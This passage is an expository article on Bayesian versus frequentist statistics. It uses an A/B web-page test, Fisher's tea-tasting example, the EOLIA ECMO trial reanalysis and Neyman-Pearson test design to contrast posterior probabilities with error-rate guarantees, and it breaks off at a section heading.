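# Bayesian statistics: measuring uncertainty or making yes-or-no decisions?

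## What data can be asked for: evidence, beliefs and decisions

In Bayesian statistics, a probability expresses how strongly a person has reason to believe a claim, and new data change that probability by a fixed mathematical rule. The approach is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman whose method was published in 1764, after his death. Mathematicians used the method for well over a century. According to Tom Siegfried's Science News article *For what you want to know, Bayes offers superior stats*, a rival school then took over in the early twentieth century, and Bayesian work came back largely because computers became powerful enough to do its calculations. Followers of the rival school, called frequentists, want to know how often a procedure would mislead its users if they applied it repeatedly.

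For example, a company shows two versions of a web page, A and B, to 10,000 visitors each per week. After one week, A has 500 conversions (visitors who did what the page is for, such as placing an order) and B has 550. Does this result favor B, and should the company act on it?

### Three questions about the same fifty conversions

The statistician Richard Royall argued that anyone looking at data like these faces three separate questions. *A reckless guide to P-values* (Lew, 2019), a chapter for pharmacologists, words them roughly as follows: what evidence do these data provide, what should I believe now that I have them, and what should I do?

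The question of evidence is whether, and how strongly, the results of 500 and 550 favour "B converts better" over "the pages convert equally". The question of belief is how confident the company should now be that B is better, given everything else it knows, including that its last six redesigns made no difference. The question of decision is whether to switch to B, stay with A or run the comparison for another week.

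The answers can seem to contradict each other. Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, gives the example of a test that is positive for 95% of people who have a disease and 2% of people who do not. When a patient tests positive, a physician can be right to draw all three of these conclusions: the patient probably does not have the disease, the patient should be treated, and the result is evidence that the patient has the disease.

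The evidence from a positive result is measured by the likelihood ratio. The result is 47.5 times more probable if the disease is present than if it is absent, whoever the patient is. Belief also depends on how common the disease is among similar patients. If one in a hundred has it, then out of 10,000 such people, 95 of the 100 sick ones and 198 of the 9,900 healthy ones test positive, so only about a third of the positives are sick. Rohde's break-even point is a starting probability of 2.06%, below which a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick. The decision to treat also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. With these numbers, treatment is the better choice if leaving a sick patient untreated does more than about twice the harm of treating a healthy one.

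The company might likewise have fair evidence for page B, still doubt that B is better, and switch anyway because switching costs nothing.

### The terms, on the two pages

Statisticians call the unknown quantity under study the parameter. Here it is δ, the true conversion rate of page B minus that of page A. The company can't observe δ, only the counts of 500 and 550 conversions. Luck accounts for some of the gap between them, since a different 10,000 visitors would have produced somewhat different counts.

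Inferring δ from the counts requires a probability model, a set of assumptions that gives a probability to every possible result. The usual model for two web pages assumes that each visitor to A converts with one fixed probability, each visitor to B converts with another, and no visitor influences any other. Lew thinks people forget about the model far too easily. A surprising result may be due to chance, a wrong hypothesis, or a model that doesn't fit the situation, and analysts typically consider only the first two. If page B was live during a sale and page A was not, the fifty extra conversions may have nothing to do with the page.

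A Bayesian analyst adds a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter before seeing the data. An analyst who has seen many redesigns make no difference would put most of the prior probability close to δ = 0. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data, and it is fully determined by the prior, the model and the counts. After seeing counts of 500 and 550, the same analyst gives more probability than before to values of δ above zero.

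A test starts from the null hypothesis, the claim that it may reject. For the two pages, this is δ = 0, or no difference. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Here, it is how often two equally good pages would end a week at least fifty conversions apart. It is not the probability that the pages are equally good. In 2016, the American Statistical Association issued a statement against that misreading and against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes some threshold. A talk from the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026) covered what has changed since then and what still needs to change.

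Part of the confusion is historical. Lew separates two procedures that most textbooks blend. In the tradition of the statistician R. A. Fisher, a p-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis on a continuous scale, and no particular action follows from it. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule, fixed before the experiment, whose only output is a decision to reject or not reject the hypothesis. Their rule does not need a p-value, and the reason to use it is its error rates.

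A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, as when the company announces a winner between two pages that convert equally well. The false positive rate, written α, is how often the procedure rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated effect is real. If B truly converted five more visitors in every thousand, power would be the share of such experiments in which the test rejected the null hypothesis. When planning the study, the experimenter trades off the false positive rate and power against the number of visitors.

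A loss function adds the consequences of mistakes, which have been left out so far. It gives a number to each action for each possible value of the parameter. If the company keeps A when B is better, its loss is the extra orders that B would have brought in, and it also loses orders if it switches to B when B is worse.

### Two readings of probability

So far, "probability" has had two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an example of each. "A particular radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years" is a claim about the physical world that holds regardless of what anyone thinks, while a speaker who says that Canberra will probably, though not certainly, get rain this week is reporting how confident they are. Such degrees of confidence, written as probabilities, are called credences. The entry also describes a third concept,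 the objective support that evidence gives to a claim.

Frequentist statistics relies on the physical reading of probability, usually as a long-run frequency. On this reading, a coin has probability one half of landing heads if it lands heads half the time over a long series of similar tosses. Bayesian statistics relies on credence. This match between schools and readings is not exact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), but it explains the most visible difference between the schools. A hypothesis has no frequency, because there is only one δ for these two pages and it is either above zero or it isn't. A strict frequentist therefore can't say that page B is "probably better", which is exactly the kind of conclusion a Bayesian wants.

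The same entry works through an old example of Fisher's. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Someone prepares five cups, tossing a coin for the order each time, and she gets all five right. A guesser would do that about once in 32 attempts, or 3% of the time. If the rule is to reject "she is guessing" only when all five answers are correct, it will wrongly credit about 3% of guessers with the skill. It will also miss most ladies who can give the right answer three times out of four, because they pass only about 24% of the time. That 24% is the power of the test against that level of skill.

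The 3% error rate is not enough to determine whether the lady who passed has the talent, because it describes only guessers. The answer also depends on how many of the ladies who take the test have the talent, which a Bayesian supplies as a prior. If the Bayesian starts with a credence of one third that she has the three-in-four skill and two thirds that she is guessing, five correct cups raise the one third to about four fifths. Someone who started at one in a thousand would still be below 1% after the same five cups. Answering the question people actually had therefore requires choosing a prior, and the two schools have long disagreed about whether that is acceptable.

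### What each school holds fixed

The two readings involve different kinds of averaging. A frequentist fixes the parameter and averages over data that might have occurred. For the web pages, this means supposing that δ is, say, zero and working out how often the procedure would indicate a difference if the test were repeated each week with new visitors. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes this as a thought experiment in which the observed data are one member of a sequence of basically identical situations. A Bayesian takes the observed counts of 500 and 550 as fixed and averages over the possible values of δ, giving more weight to values with higher posterior probability.

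A researcher's plan for when to stop collecting data can change the result of a test. In another version of the tea tasting, two researchers watch the same lady get five cups right and then one wrong. One had planned on six cups whatever happened. The other had planned to stop at the first mistake, or after six cups if she made none. For the first researcher, a guesser would get five or more cups right in seven of the 64 equally likely sequences, about 11%, which is too many for a test with a 5% false positive rate. For the second, five of those seven sequences could not have happened, because the experiment would have ended sooner. The other two make up about 3% of the 64, so the second researcher may reject the null hypothesis while the first may not, even though their data are identical.

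A Bayesian with a given prior would reach the same posterior in both cases, because the calculation uses only the cups that were actually poured. Some people find it absurd that a researcher's private plans should change the conclusion drawn from the same cups. Others think the plan should matter, because a method that ignores it gives no grounds for objecting when someone keeps collecting data until the answer suits them.

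### Who answers which question

Royall proposed settling the dispute between the schools by giving each its own question. Bayesian posteriors would address what to believe, Neyman and Pearson's long-run error rates would guide what to do, and the likelihood ratio, which was 47.5 in the medical case, would measure the evidence.

One of Rohde's examples shows why a verdict is a poor measure of evidence. The chance of success on each of 30 trials is either one quarter or three quarters, and the null hypothesis is that it is one quarter. The most powerful test with a false positive rate of about 5% rejects the null hypothesis at 12 successes or more. Yet exactly 12 successes are 729 times as probable if the chance is one quarter as if it is three quarters, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the data favour. The test is sound as a policy for repeated use, since it rarely errs in either direction,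 but its rejection at 12 successes is not evidence for three quarters.

In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (Error Statistics, 2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects all three assignments. In her example, someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. By Royall's measure, this supports "all 52 cards are aces of diamonds" over "the deck is normal" by a factor of 52. Whatever the card, the measure would favor a deck made up entirely of that card. Royall replied that this is strong evidence, but that prior belief properly outweighs it. Mayo thinks evidence has to come from tests that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false, so error rates are again needed to judge evidence.

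The sources also agree less about action than the division of questions among statistical schools suggests. Lew follows Royall in assigning decisions to Neyman and Pearson's methods, provided that the experimenter sets α in advance and uses a loss function to inform the design. In Rohde's example, a physician decides whether to treat by weighting the losses by the posterior probability of disease, which is an entirely Bayesian calculation. *Applied statistics* (2007) also favours the Bayesian approach, at least for decisions in the narrow sense. Where possible, it recommends combining an evidence-based prior with a utility function, which is a loss function with the sign reversed. It also cautions that many investigations ultimately aim at a decision but don't need a rule that dictates it as soon as the data arrive.

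There is a strong case for using Bayesian methods to work out what to believe, but using them to decide what to do is contested. The purpose of Bayesian statistics is therefore open to dispute, and there are three positions on it.

On the narrowest view, Bayesian statistics only measures uncertainty. The analyst gives the company a posterior for δ, and the company decides what to do with it. Dennis Lindley's definition of the problem of inference as "how degrees of belief are altered by data", which Rohde quotes, fits this view, though a definition of inference need not cover the whole subject.

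The opposite position is that Bayesian statistics is entirely a theory of decision, and that a posterior is unfinished until someone has used it to make a decision. Frederick J. Ross extends this view to all of statistics, writing that "the real purpose is to choose an action based on data", a passage that Pythonic Perambulations' *On Frequentism and Fried Chicken* quotes to argue against. Some Bayesians came to the field through decision theory. In *Bayesian Statistics*, a Royal Statistical Society discussion paper, a statistician looking back on their career says they had not enjoyed or really understood an introductory statistics course, and became a Bayesian in 1971 through a course based on DeGroot's *Optimal Statistical Decisions*.

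The remaining position is that Bayesian statistics measures uncertainty and can be extended to decisions when somebody has one to make. The textbook section *Beliefs, decisions and long-term error* argues that Bayesians can add a decision procedure to their probabilities but do not have to, whereas Neyman and Pearson's method makes no sense without a rule for choosing. On this view, the company can stop at the posterior if it only wants to know how the pages compare. If it wants to pick one, it also has to decide how much each kind of mistake would matter, which the data from the 20,000 visitors cannot show. If it then chooses by a fixed rule, anyone can check how often that rule goes wrong, as they would for a frequentist test.

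## Putting a probability on the unknown quantity

To find the probability that page B is better, a Bayesian analyst chooses a prior, calculates how probable the observed counts would be for each possible value of the parameter, combines the two with Bayes' theorem and reports the posterior. The calculation for two web pages fits on a sheet of paper.

### From counts to a posterior

We start with page B alone and call its true conversion rate θ. An analyst who knows nothing about typical conversion rates for web pages might use a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally probable.

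We also need the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter. Under the usual model, the probability of 550 conversions among 10,000 visitors is proportional to θ⁵⁵⁰ × (1 − θ)⁹⁴⁵⁰. A count of 550 is about 13 times as probable at a rate of 5.5% as at 5%, and it is practically impossible at 4%.

Bayes' theorem multiplies prior and likelihood at every value of θ and rescales the result:

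posterior(θ) = likelihood(θ) × prior(θ) ÷ K

Here K is the total of likelihood × prior over all values of θ, so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives a shortcut for data of this kind. The Beta(a, b) distribution is a curve over the rates from 0 to 100% whose height is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying it by the likelihood only adds to the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior followed by y conversions among n visitors gives a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), so the posterior is Beta(501, 9501) for page A and Beta(551, 9451) for page B. For models with no such shortcut, a computer draws a large random sample from the posterior.

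With this many visitors, both Beta curves are almost exactly normal (bell-shaped). The curve for page A has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.218 percentage points, and the curve for page B has a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 0.228 points. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. The posterior for δ therefore has a mean of 0.50 points and a standard deviation of √(0.218² + 0.228²) = 0.315 points.

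δ has a 95% posterior probability of lying within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, between about −0.12 and 1.12 points. This range is called a 95% credible interval. Zero lies 1.59 standard deviations below the mean, and 94% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the probability that B is better is about 0.94. The same curve gives a probability of about 0.83 that B is better by at least 0.2 points.

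### Why a sceptic expects a smaller gain

The flat prior is a less reasonable assumption than it looks. If each page's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, then before seeing any data there is a 98% chance that the two rates differ by more than one percentage point. Nobody who has run a website would believe that, especially at a company whose last six redesigns made no difference.

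A more realistic prior for δ might be a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. It favours neither page and puts about 95% probability on a true difference of less than 0.6 points in either direction.

When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed difference. Each weight is one divided by the variance, so the more precise source counts for more. The prior's weight is 1/0.3² = 11.1 and the data's is 1/0.315² = 10.1:

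posterior mean = (11.1 × 0 + 10.1 × 0.50) ÷ (11.1 + 10.1) = 0.24 points

The posterior standard deviation is 1/√21.2, or about 0.22 points. The credible interval becomes −0.19 to 0.66, and the probability that B is better falls from 0.94 to about 0.86.

Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean shrinkage. Here it halves the observed gain of 0.50 points. If most redesigns have small effects, an observed gain of that size is more often a small improvement inflated by chance than a large one reduced by chance, so the best guess at the true gain is lower than the observed one.

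### Giving zero a probability of its own

Both priors spread probability smoothly, so they give no probability to δ being exactly zero. That would be wrong for someone who thinks the pages may be truly equivalent, perhaps because the only change was to a footer that nobody reads. They can put a probability of, say, one half on δ = 0 and spread the other half over the normal curve from before.

To update the lump, the analyst needs a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, averaged over each hypothesis's prior. The data have a single probability under "no difference", but under "some difference" their probability depends on δ, so the analyst averages it over the possible values of δ, weighted by the prior. For an observed difference of 0.50 points, the Bayes factor is about 1.3 in favour of "some difference".

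Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Even odds become 1.3 to 1 in favor of a difference, so the probability that the pages are exactly equal drops only from 50% to 43%. The probability that B is better is 49%, and the probability that A is better is 8%. With the smooth prior, the same data would have given B an 86% probability of being better, because that prior assigns zero probability to an exact tie.

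The Bayes factor also depends heavily on how large a difference the alternative allows for. If the normal curve had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 0.3, most of its probability would go to differences far larger than the observed one, and the data would favour "no difference" by about 2.8 to 1. With a large enough sample, this effect can make a Bayesian analysis and a significance test contradict each other, which is known as Lindley's paradox. Sosa and colleagues point out that Bayesian and frequentist estimates and intervals tend to agree as the sample grows, but that this agreement does not generally extend to hypothesis tests. Someone who reports a Bayes factor should therefore say which alternative it compares with zero.

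### What a credence promises

The first benefit of the Bayesian approach is coherence, which means that the probabilities obey the rules of probability. Suppose a manager assigns a probability of 0.94 to B being better and 0.10 to B not being better, and bets accordingly. The manager pays 94 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if B is better and 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the manager has spent $1.04 to receive $1, whether or not B is better. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, cites Bruno de Finetti's result that a person avoids Dutch books exactly when their probabilities obey the usual rules.

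It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Metzger, in *What Do Bayesians Guarantee?*, treats it as a serious advantage because Bayesians, unlike frequentists, cannot be Dutch-booked. Lindley, a critic of significance tests, concedes that a Dutch book can rarely be made against them. Statisticians tend to study one problem at a time, and trouble arises when they combine statements, such as when they pool several experiments that each have their own significance level.

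The second promise is calibration, on average over the prior. Suppose the company tests thousands of redesigns whose true effects follow the sceptical prior, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Among the tests that show a gain of 0.50 points, the new page is better in about 86%, which is the probability the sceptic would give. An analyst with a flat prior would give 94% for the same tests and would be wrong more than twice as often as expected.

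This guarantee holds only if the prior and the model are right. J. A. Nelder objected in a comment on Lindley's paper that "we can be coherent and wrong, because the world is not as assumed". If page B was live during a sale, a coherent analyst will grow more confident in a false conclusion as visitors arrive.

Lindley gives an example from physics. New estimates of the gravitational constant usually fall outside the error limits of earlier ones, because the instruments were biased and the limits reflected only random scatter. Lindley blames frequentist methods and says that a Bayesian would include a probability distribution for the bias. That helps if the physicist suspects a bias, but applying Bayes' theorem won't lead the physicist to suspect one. Lindley's advice to test a posterior by its predictions is a better safeguard. Nobody will ever observe δ, but the company can score the analyst's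 forecasts of next week's conversions against the results, as meteorologists score forecasts of rain.

A credence also doesn't measure how often the analyst would be misled if the pages were equal. That rate depends partly on how many times the analyst looked at the data before stopping.

### The case for reporting it and stopping there

Lindley calls the posterior "a complete description of your current understanding" of the parameter. A frequentist has to choose among estimates, intervals and tests, and much of statistical theory is about which of them is best. On Lindley's view, a Bayesian doesn't need that theory, because there is only one posterior to report.

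He also argues for keeping probabilities separate from decisions, because people want to understand the world whether or not they are about to act on it, and because they need to share what they know with people who have different things at stake. Two passengers on a thousand-mile flight can use the same accident statistics, although one is elderly and at risk of circulatory problems from hours in a cramped seat and the other is an executive who has to reach an important meeting. If a statistician gave them only a combined measure of risk, neither could extract the part that applied to them. Similarly, an engineer and a finance director can share the figure of 0.86 for page B and disagree about whether the switch is worth the trouble.

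Andrew Gelman makes a more practical case in *It's not so hard to move away from hypothesis testing* (2017). A correspondent worried that giving up yes-or-no conclusions would create an enormous amount of work for researchers, including a full decision analysis for every study. Gelman replied that his own analyses in social science and public health don't look very different from classical ones. He mainly differs in modeling the quantity of interest directly instead of setting up discrete hypotheses about it.

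Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, wants researchers to stop calling trials "positive" or "negative". In *Bayesian vs. Frequentist Statements About Treatment Efficacy* (2017), he imagines a trial of a blood pressure drug with a p-value of 0.4. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the drug did not improve blood pressure, though many authors would write that. The accurate frequentist statement is that the trial found no evidence against "no difference" and that more data are needed. Harrell's Bayesian version gives a probability of 0.67 that the drug lowers blood pressure and 0.53 that the two treatments are within 3 mmHg of each other. Because the second probability is only 0.53, the trial has not shown the treatments to be similar either.

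One reader of Gelman's post objected that a researcher with a posterior probability of 84% still has to decide whether to run a follow-up study. This is consistent with Lindley's view that an inference is only valuable if someone can use it to act. He argues for keeping the probability separate from the decision, but his argument leaves open who should make the decision and how.

### A "negative" trial with a 96% chance of benefit

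The EOLIA trial shows how much the way a result is reported can matter. It tested ECMO, a machine that takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, in patients with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. After 60 days, 44 of the 124 patients assigned to early ECMO had died (35%), compared with 57 of the 125 assigned to ordinary ventilation (46%). The relative risk, the first death rate divided by the second, was 0.76, and the p-value was 0.09.

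Because 0.09 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, the investigators reported that mortality was not significantly lower with early ECMO. According to *Unsuccessful and Successful Clinical Trials in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the result reduced enthusiasm for the treatment. But the trial was unlikely to settle the question. Its planners had designed it to detect a fall in mortality from 60% to 40%, which *Extracorporeal Life Support*, a review of the evidence, considers unrealistic. *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that the trial also stopped at 75% of its planned recruitment under a futility rule, and that 28% of the control group crossed over to ECMO as a rescue treatment. Of the editorials that accompanied the trial, one concluded that routine ECMO was not superior to keeping it for rescue, and another that ECMO probably had some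 benefit.

Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalysed the same deaths with a range of priors. They described the strength of most priors by the size of an imaginary earlier trial that would justify it. They centred the sceptical priors on no effect and allowed only a 5% probability of a benefit as large as a chosen benchmark. For the strongly sceptical prior, the benchmark was the effect of gentler ventilation in a classic trial of the same condition.

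They also built a prior from one randomised trial and two non-randomised studies of ECMO. They then repeated the analysis, giving each earlier patient less weight than an EOLIA patient, because the earlier studies might not be comparable with EOLIA. The table gives the resulting probabilities that early ECMO reduces 60-day mortality by any amount, by at least 2 percentage points and by at least 10.

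| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Any benefit | At least 2 points | At least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | Essentially none | 96% | 92% | 53% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, 33% lower risk | 99% | 98% | 65% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, 22% lower risk | 99% | 97% | 51% |
| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 93% | 86% | 30% |
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 88% | 78% | 13% |
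| Past studies, full weight | Three real studies | 99% | 98% | 79% |
| Past studies, weight cut by 75% | The same three studies | 98% | 97% | 66% |

The 96% in the first row comes from the same evidence as the p-value of 0.09. With a prior this flat, the probability of benefit is close to one minus half the p-value, though the two numbers measure different things. The Bayesian analysis adds a direct answer to the question doctors were asking, along with probabilities for benefits of different sizes. It is hard to conclude from the "any benefit" column that ECMO doesn't work, or from the last column that it saves one patient in ten, since that probability runs from 13% to 79% depending on the prior.

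Goligher and colleagues planned the reanalysis after EOLIA's results were public and did not register it in advance. A health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, warns of confirmation bias and of "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one gives a welcome result. It also suggests that the flexible priors could account for the apparent benefit.

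The worry about timing is fair, though the reanalysis kept EOLIA's original outcome. The worry about priors is weaker, because the minimally informative prior contributes almost nothing and still gives 96%, and the sceptical priors lower the figure. But no choice of prior can fix the trial's flaws, and the crossovers and early stopping affect every row of the table.

### Whose prior?

The oldest objection to this approach is that the prior is somebody's opinion. The statistician Norm Matloff raised it with Harrell in an exchange on X in March 2025, which Matloff (2025) collected as *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*. Matloff accepts priors that express what people know but objects to priors that express what they feel, because feelings differ from one doctor to another and cannot be checked against data. He says investors may use hunches with their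 own money, but hunches have no place in medical research because it is a public good. In his view, frequentist assumptions are different because an analyst can check them against the data, for instance by looking at whether a measurement is roughly normally distributed.

Harrell answered that even this check needs a surprisingly large sample, and that the objectivity of frequentist methods is an "old illusion". The tea tasting gives some support to the second point, because two researchers with identical cups reached different results when they had different private plans about when to stop. Lindley adds that the model for the data is also a judgment, and that it seems objective mainly because people tend to agree about it. But these arguments show only that frequentists make judgments too, and a patient might still prefer an analysis with fewer of them.

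Lindley also argues that disagreement fades as data accumulate. If the two pages kept the same conversion rates for ten weeks, the sceptic's estimate of the gain would rise from 0.24 to 0.45 points, close to the 0.50 estimated by the analyst with a flat prior. This argument describes large experiments well, but it helps little with EOLIA, where doctors had data from 249 patients and had to decide how to treat the next one.

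For small samples, the usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different priors and publishing all the results. When another participant in the thread suggested this, Matloff responded that if the priors all give the same result, the analysis is "basically back to the frequentist realm", and if they don't, nobody can say which result is correct.

The first half of the dilemma isn't convincing, because even when every reasonable prior gives a high probability that ECMO helps, the conclusion is still a probability that ECMO helps, which a p-value never is. The second half is stronger, because a sensitivity analysis cannot pick the right prior, and Goligher and colleagues leave readers to find the row that best matches their own view. But the analysis does show which conclusions depend on that choice. For EOLIA, changing the prior undermines the claim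 of a large benefit but not the claim of some benefit.

A sceptical prior handles the problem differently, by treating a large effect as unlikely from the start. Harrell's blood pressure example uses one that is fixed before the trial, centred on zero, and gives only a 5% probability that the treatments differ by more than 10 mmHg. If the posterior still favours the drug, nobody can attribute that to the researchers' enthusiasm. But somebody must decide how sceptical to be. The most sceptical prior used by Goligher and colleagues carries as much weight as a trial slightly larger than EOLIA that found no effect. No ECMO study of that size existed, and they doubt that anyone could justify more scepticism. A sceptical prior also understates the effect of a treatment that really is much better.

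Estimating the prior from past experiments, a method called empirical Bayes, comes closest to satisfying Matloff. He accepts it, and regards a prior based on real data as frequentist anyway. Suppose the company has records of several hundred earlier tests of the same size as this one, and the observed differences have a standard deviation of 0.435 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.315. Variances add, so the true differences must have a standard deviation of about √(0.435² − 0.315²) = 0.3 points. This gives the same sceptical prior as before, but from data instead of personal judgement.

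It does assume that page B is the same kind of change as the earlier redesigns. Nelder objected to Lindley that an analyst can assume several data sets are interchangeable despite strong evidence in the data that they are not. If the past tests changed the colours of buttons and page B is a completely new checkout, the spread of their results is weak evidence about δ. The company could give the old tests less weight, as Goligher's team did with the earlier ECMO studies, but it would have to judge for itself how much less.

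## Building a yes-or-no test with guaranteed error rates

If the company's analysts can't agree on a prior, they can instead use a decision rule whose error rates they know in advance. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson doubted that probability theory alone could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" whose users would not be wrong too often in the long run. In a second 1933 paper, they asked which conclusions would hold whatever the prior probabilities were. To use such a rule, the company has to make most of its choices before the first visitor arrives.

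### Planning the comparison

The company first states a null hypothesis, δ = 0, and an alternative, δ ≠ 0. The alternative includes differences in both directions because the company would also want to know if page B were worse, so the test is called two-sided.

Next it fixes the false positive rate. With the customary α = 0.05, one in twenty comparisons of equally good pages will produce a false winner. The mathematics doesn't require that figure. Neyman and Pearson recalled an old problem about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the consequences, so they left it to the investigator to balance the two kinds of error.

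The company then chooses an effect worth detecting. Suppose it wants 80% power to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.5%. An analyst who doubts that B is any better can still plan the test around this half-point rise, because it is not a forecast.

These choices determine the sample size. The test uses a statistic called z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the difference due to chance. If the pages are equally good, z varies around zero and falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of experiments, so the rule is to reject the null hypothesis when that happens. If B is truly half a point better, z has the same spread but a higher centre, equal to the true difference divided by the standard error. For 80% of z values to exceed 1.96, the centre must be 0.84 above that, at 2.80. The standard error must then be 0.5 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.18 percentage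 points.

The variance of a single visitor's outcome is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on page A and 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.0520 on page B. The number of visitors needed per page is

n = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.0520) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 31,200

At 10,000 visitors per page per week, that takes just over three weeks. Small effects need large samples, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To detect a rise of a quarter of a point, the company would need about 122,000 visitors per page, or twelve weeks.

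Many other rules have a false positive rate of 5%. The company could reject the null hypothesis whenever a twenty-sided die lands on one, but the power of that rule would also be 5%. Neyman and Pearson's main result identifies the most powerful rule for a given α when there are two exact hypotheses. The analyst ranks every possible result by how many times more probable it is under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. Starting from the top, the analyst adds results to the set that leads to rejection until their combined probability under the null hypothesis reaches α. No single rule is the most powerful against both gains and losses, so the usual two-sided test splits the 5% evenly between them.

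### The verdict after one week

Suppose an impatient manager had planned the test for one week only, with 10,000 visitors per page. To calculate the standard error, the analyst needs an estimate of the conversion rate. Neyman and Pearson discuss this very problem, and point out that the null hypothesis gives both pages the same rate, so the best estimate pools the two samples. Here that is 1,050 conversions among 20,000 visitors, or 5.25%. The standard error is 0.315 points, so

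z = 0.50 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 1.59

The two-sided p-value is about 0.11, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Page B led by 50 conversions, but it would have needed a lead of about 62 for the test to reject.

That is weak evidence that the pages are equal. With one week of data, the test's power against a half-point rise is only about 35%, so it would usually fail to reject even if B were as good as the company hoped. Neyman and Pearson allowed for this by letting the investigator remain in doubt instead of accepting the null hypothesis.

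If the company had planned for 31,200 visitors per page and seen the same two rates at the end, z would have been 2.80 and the p-value about 0.005, so the test would have rejected the null hypothesis. But if the company plans for three weeks and applies the rule after each week, it loses the 5% guarantee, which is calculated for applying the rule once, at the planned sample size.

### What the 5% covers

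The guarantee covers how often the decision rule errs, and it holds without anyone judging how likely the pages are to differ. If the pages are equally good, the rule wrongly finds a difference in 5% of experiments, whether both convert at 5% or both at 15%. If page A converts at about 5% and page B is at least half a percentage point better, the planned three-week test detects the difference at least 80% of the time.

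*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (Melis, 2026), a paper on finding the fastest of several programs, contrasts this with the usual Bayesian assurance. A frequentist who promises a correct decision with probability 0.95 means at least 0.95 whatever the true difference, while a Bayesian means 0.95 on average over the prior distribution of differences. The frequentist promise is stronger in that respect, but it still depends on the probability model. For example, if customers return several times a week and the analyst counts each visit as a new visitor, chance differences will be larger than the formula assumes, and the rule will produce more than 5% false positives.

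Melis also distinguishes between two questions. Before the experiment, the company can ask how likely its procedure is to lead to the right decision. Afterwards, it can ask how likely it is that the decision it made was right. The 5% applies to the first question, but people routinely use it to answer the second.

The numbers can be quite different. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, consider a testing programme in which 30% of changes have a real effect, α is 0.05 and power is 0.85. Out of 1,000 such tests:

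| | Test rejects | Test does not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change has a real effect | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Change has no effect | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 35 out of 700, or the guaranteed 5%. But 35 of the 290 positive verdicts are false, which is 12%. If only 10% of changes had a real effect, that share would rise to 35% with the same test. A company whose last six redesigns made no difference should probably worry more about the share of positive verdicts that are false than about the false positive rate.

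Even the 12% is an average over strong and weak results. Suppose every change with a real effect improves the page by the same amount, which the test has 85% power to detect. Then a positive result that only just reaches z = 1.96 has about a 37% chance of being false, while a result at z = 4 has about a 0.1% chance. Both get the same verdict, so someone who sees only the verdict can't tell them apart.

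Harrell (2017) makes the same complaint about drug trials in *p-values and Type I Errors are Not the Probabilities We Need*. He calls the probability that an approved drug doesn't work "regulator's regret". As in the tea tasting, the false positive rate doesn't give this probability, because it describes only drugs with no effect. Harrell would calculate it as one minus the posterior probability that the drug works.

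Harrell, however, would object to the table above because it gives 70% of the probability to an effect of exactly zero, and he thinks hardly any treatment has such an effect. The psychologist Daniel Lakens replied below the post that the null hypothesis can be true, unless one believes that everything affects everything else by amounts too small ever to measure. If Harrell is right, a company should count verdicts that pick the worse page, not verdicts that pick a winner between identical pages. The share of verdicts that pick the worse page would still depend on how large the effects of the company's redesigns tend to be, which α does not reflect.

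### When a p-value and a posterior agree

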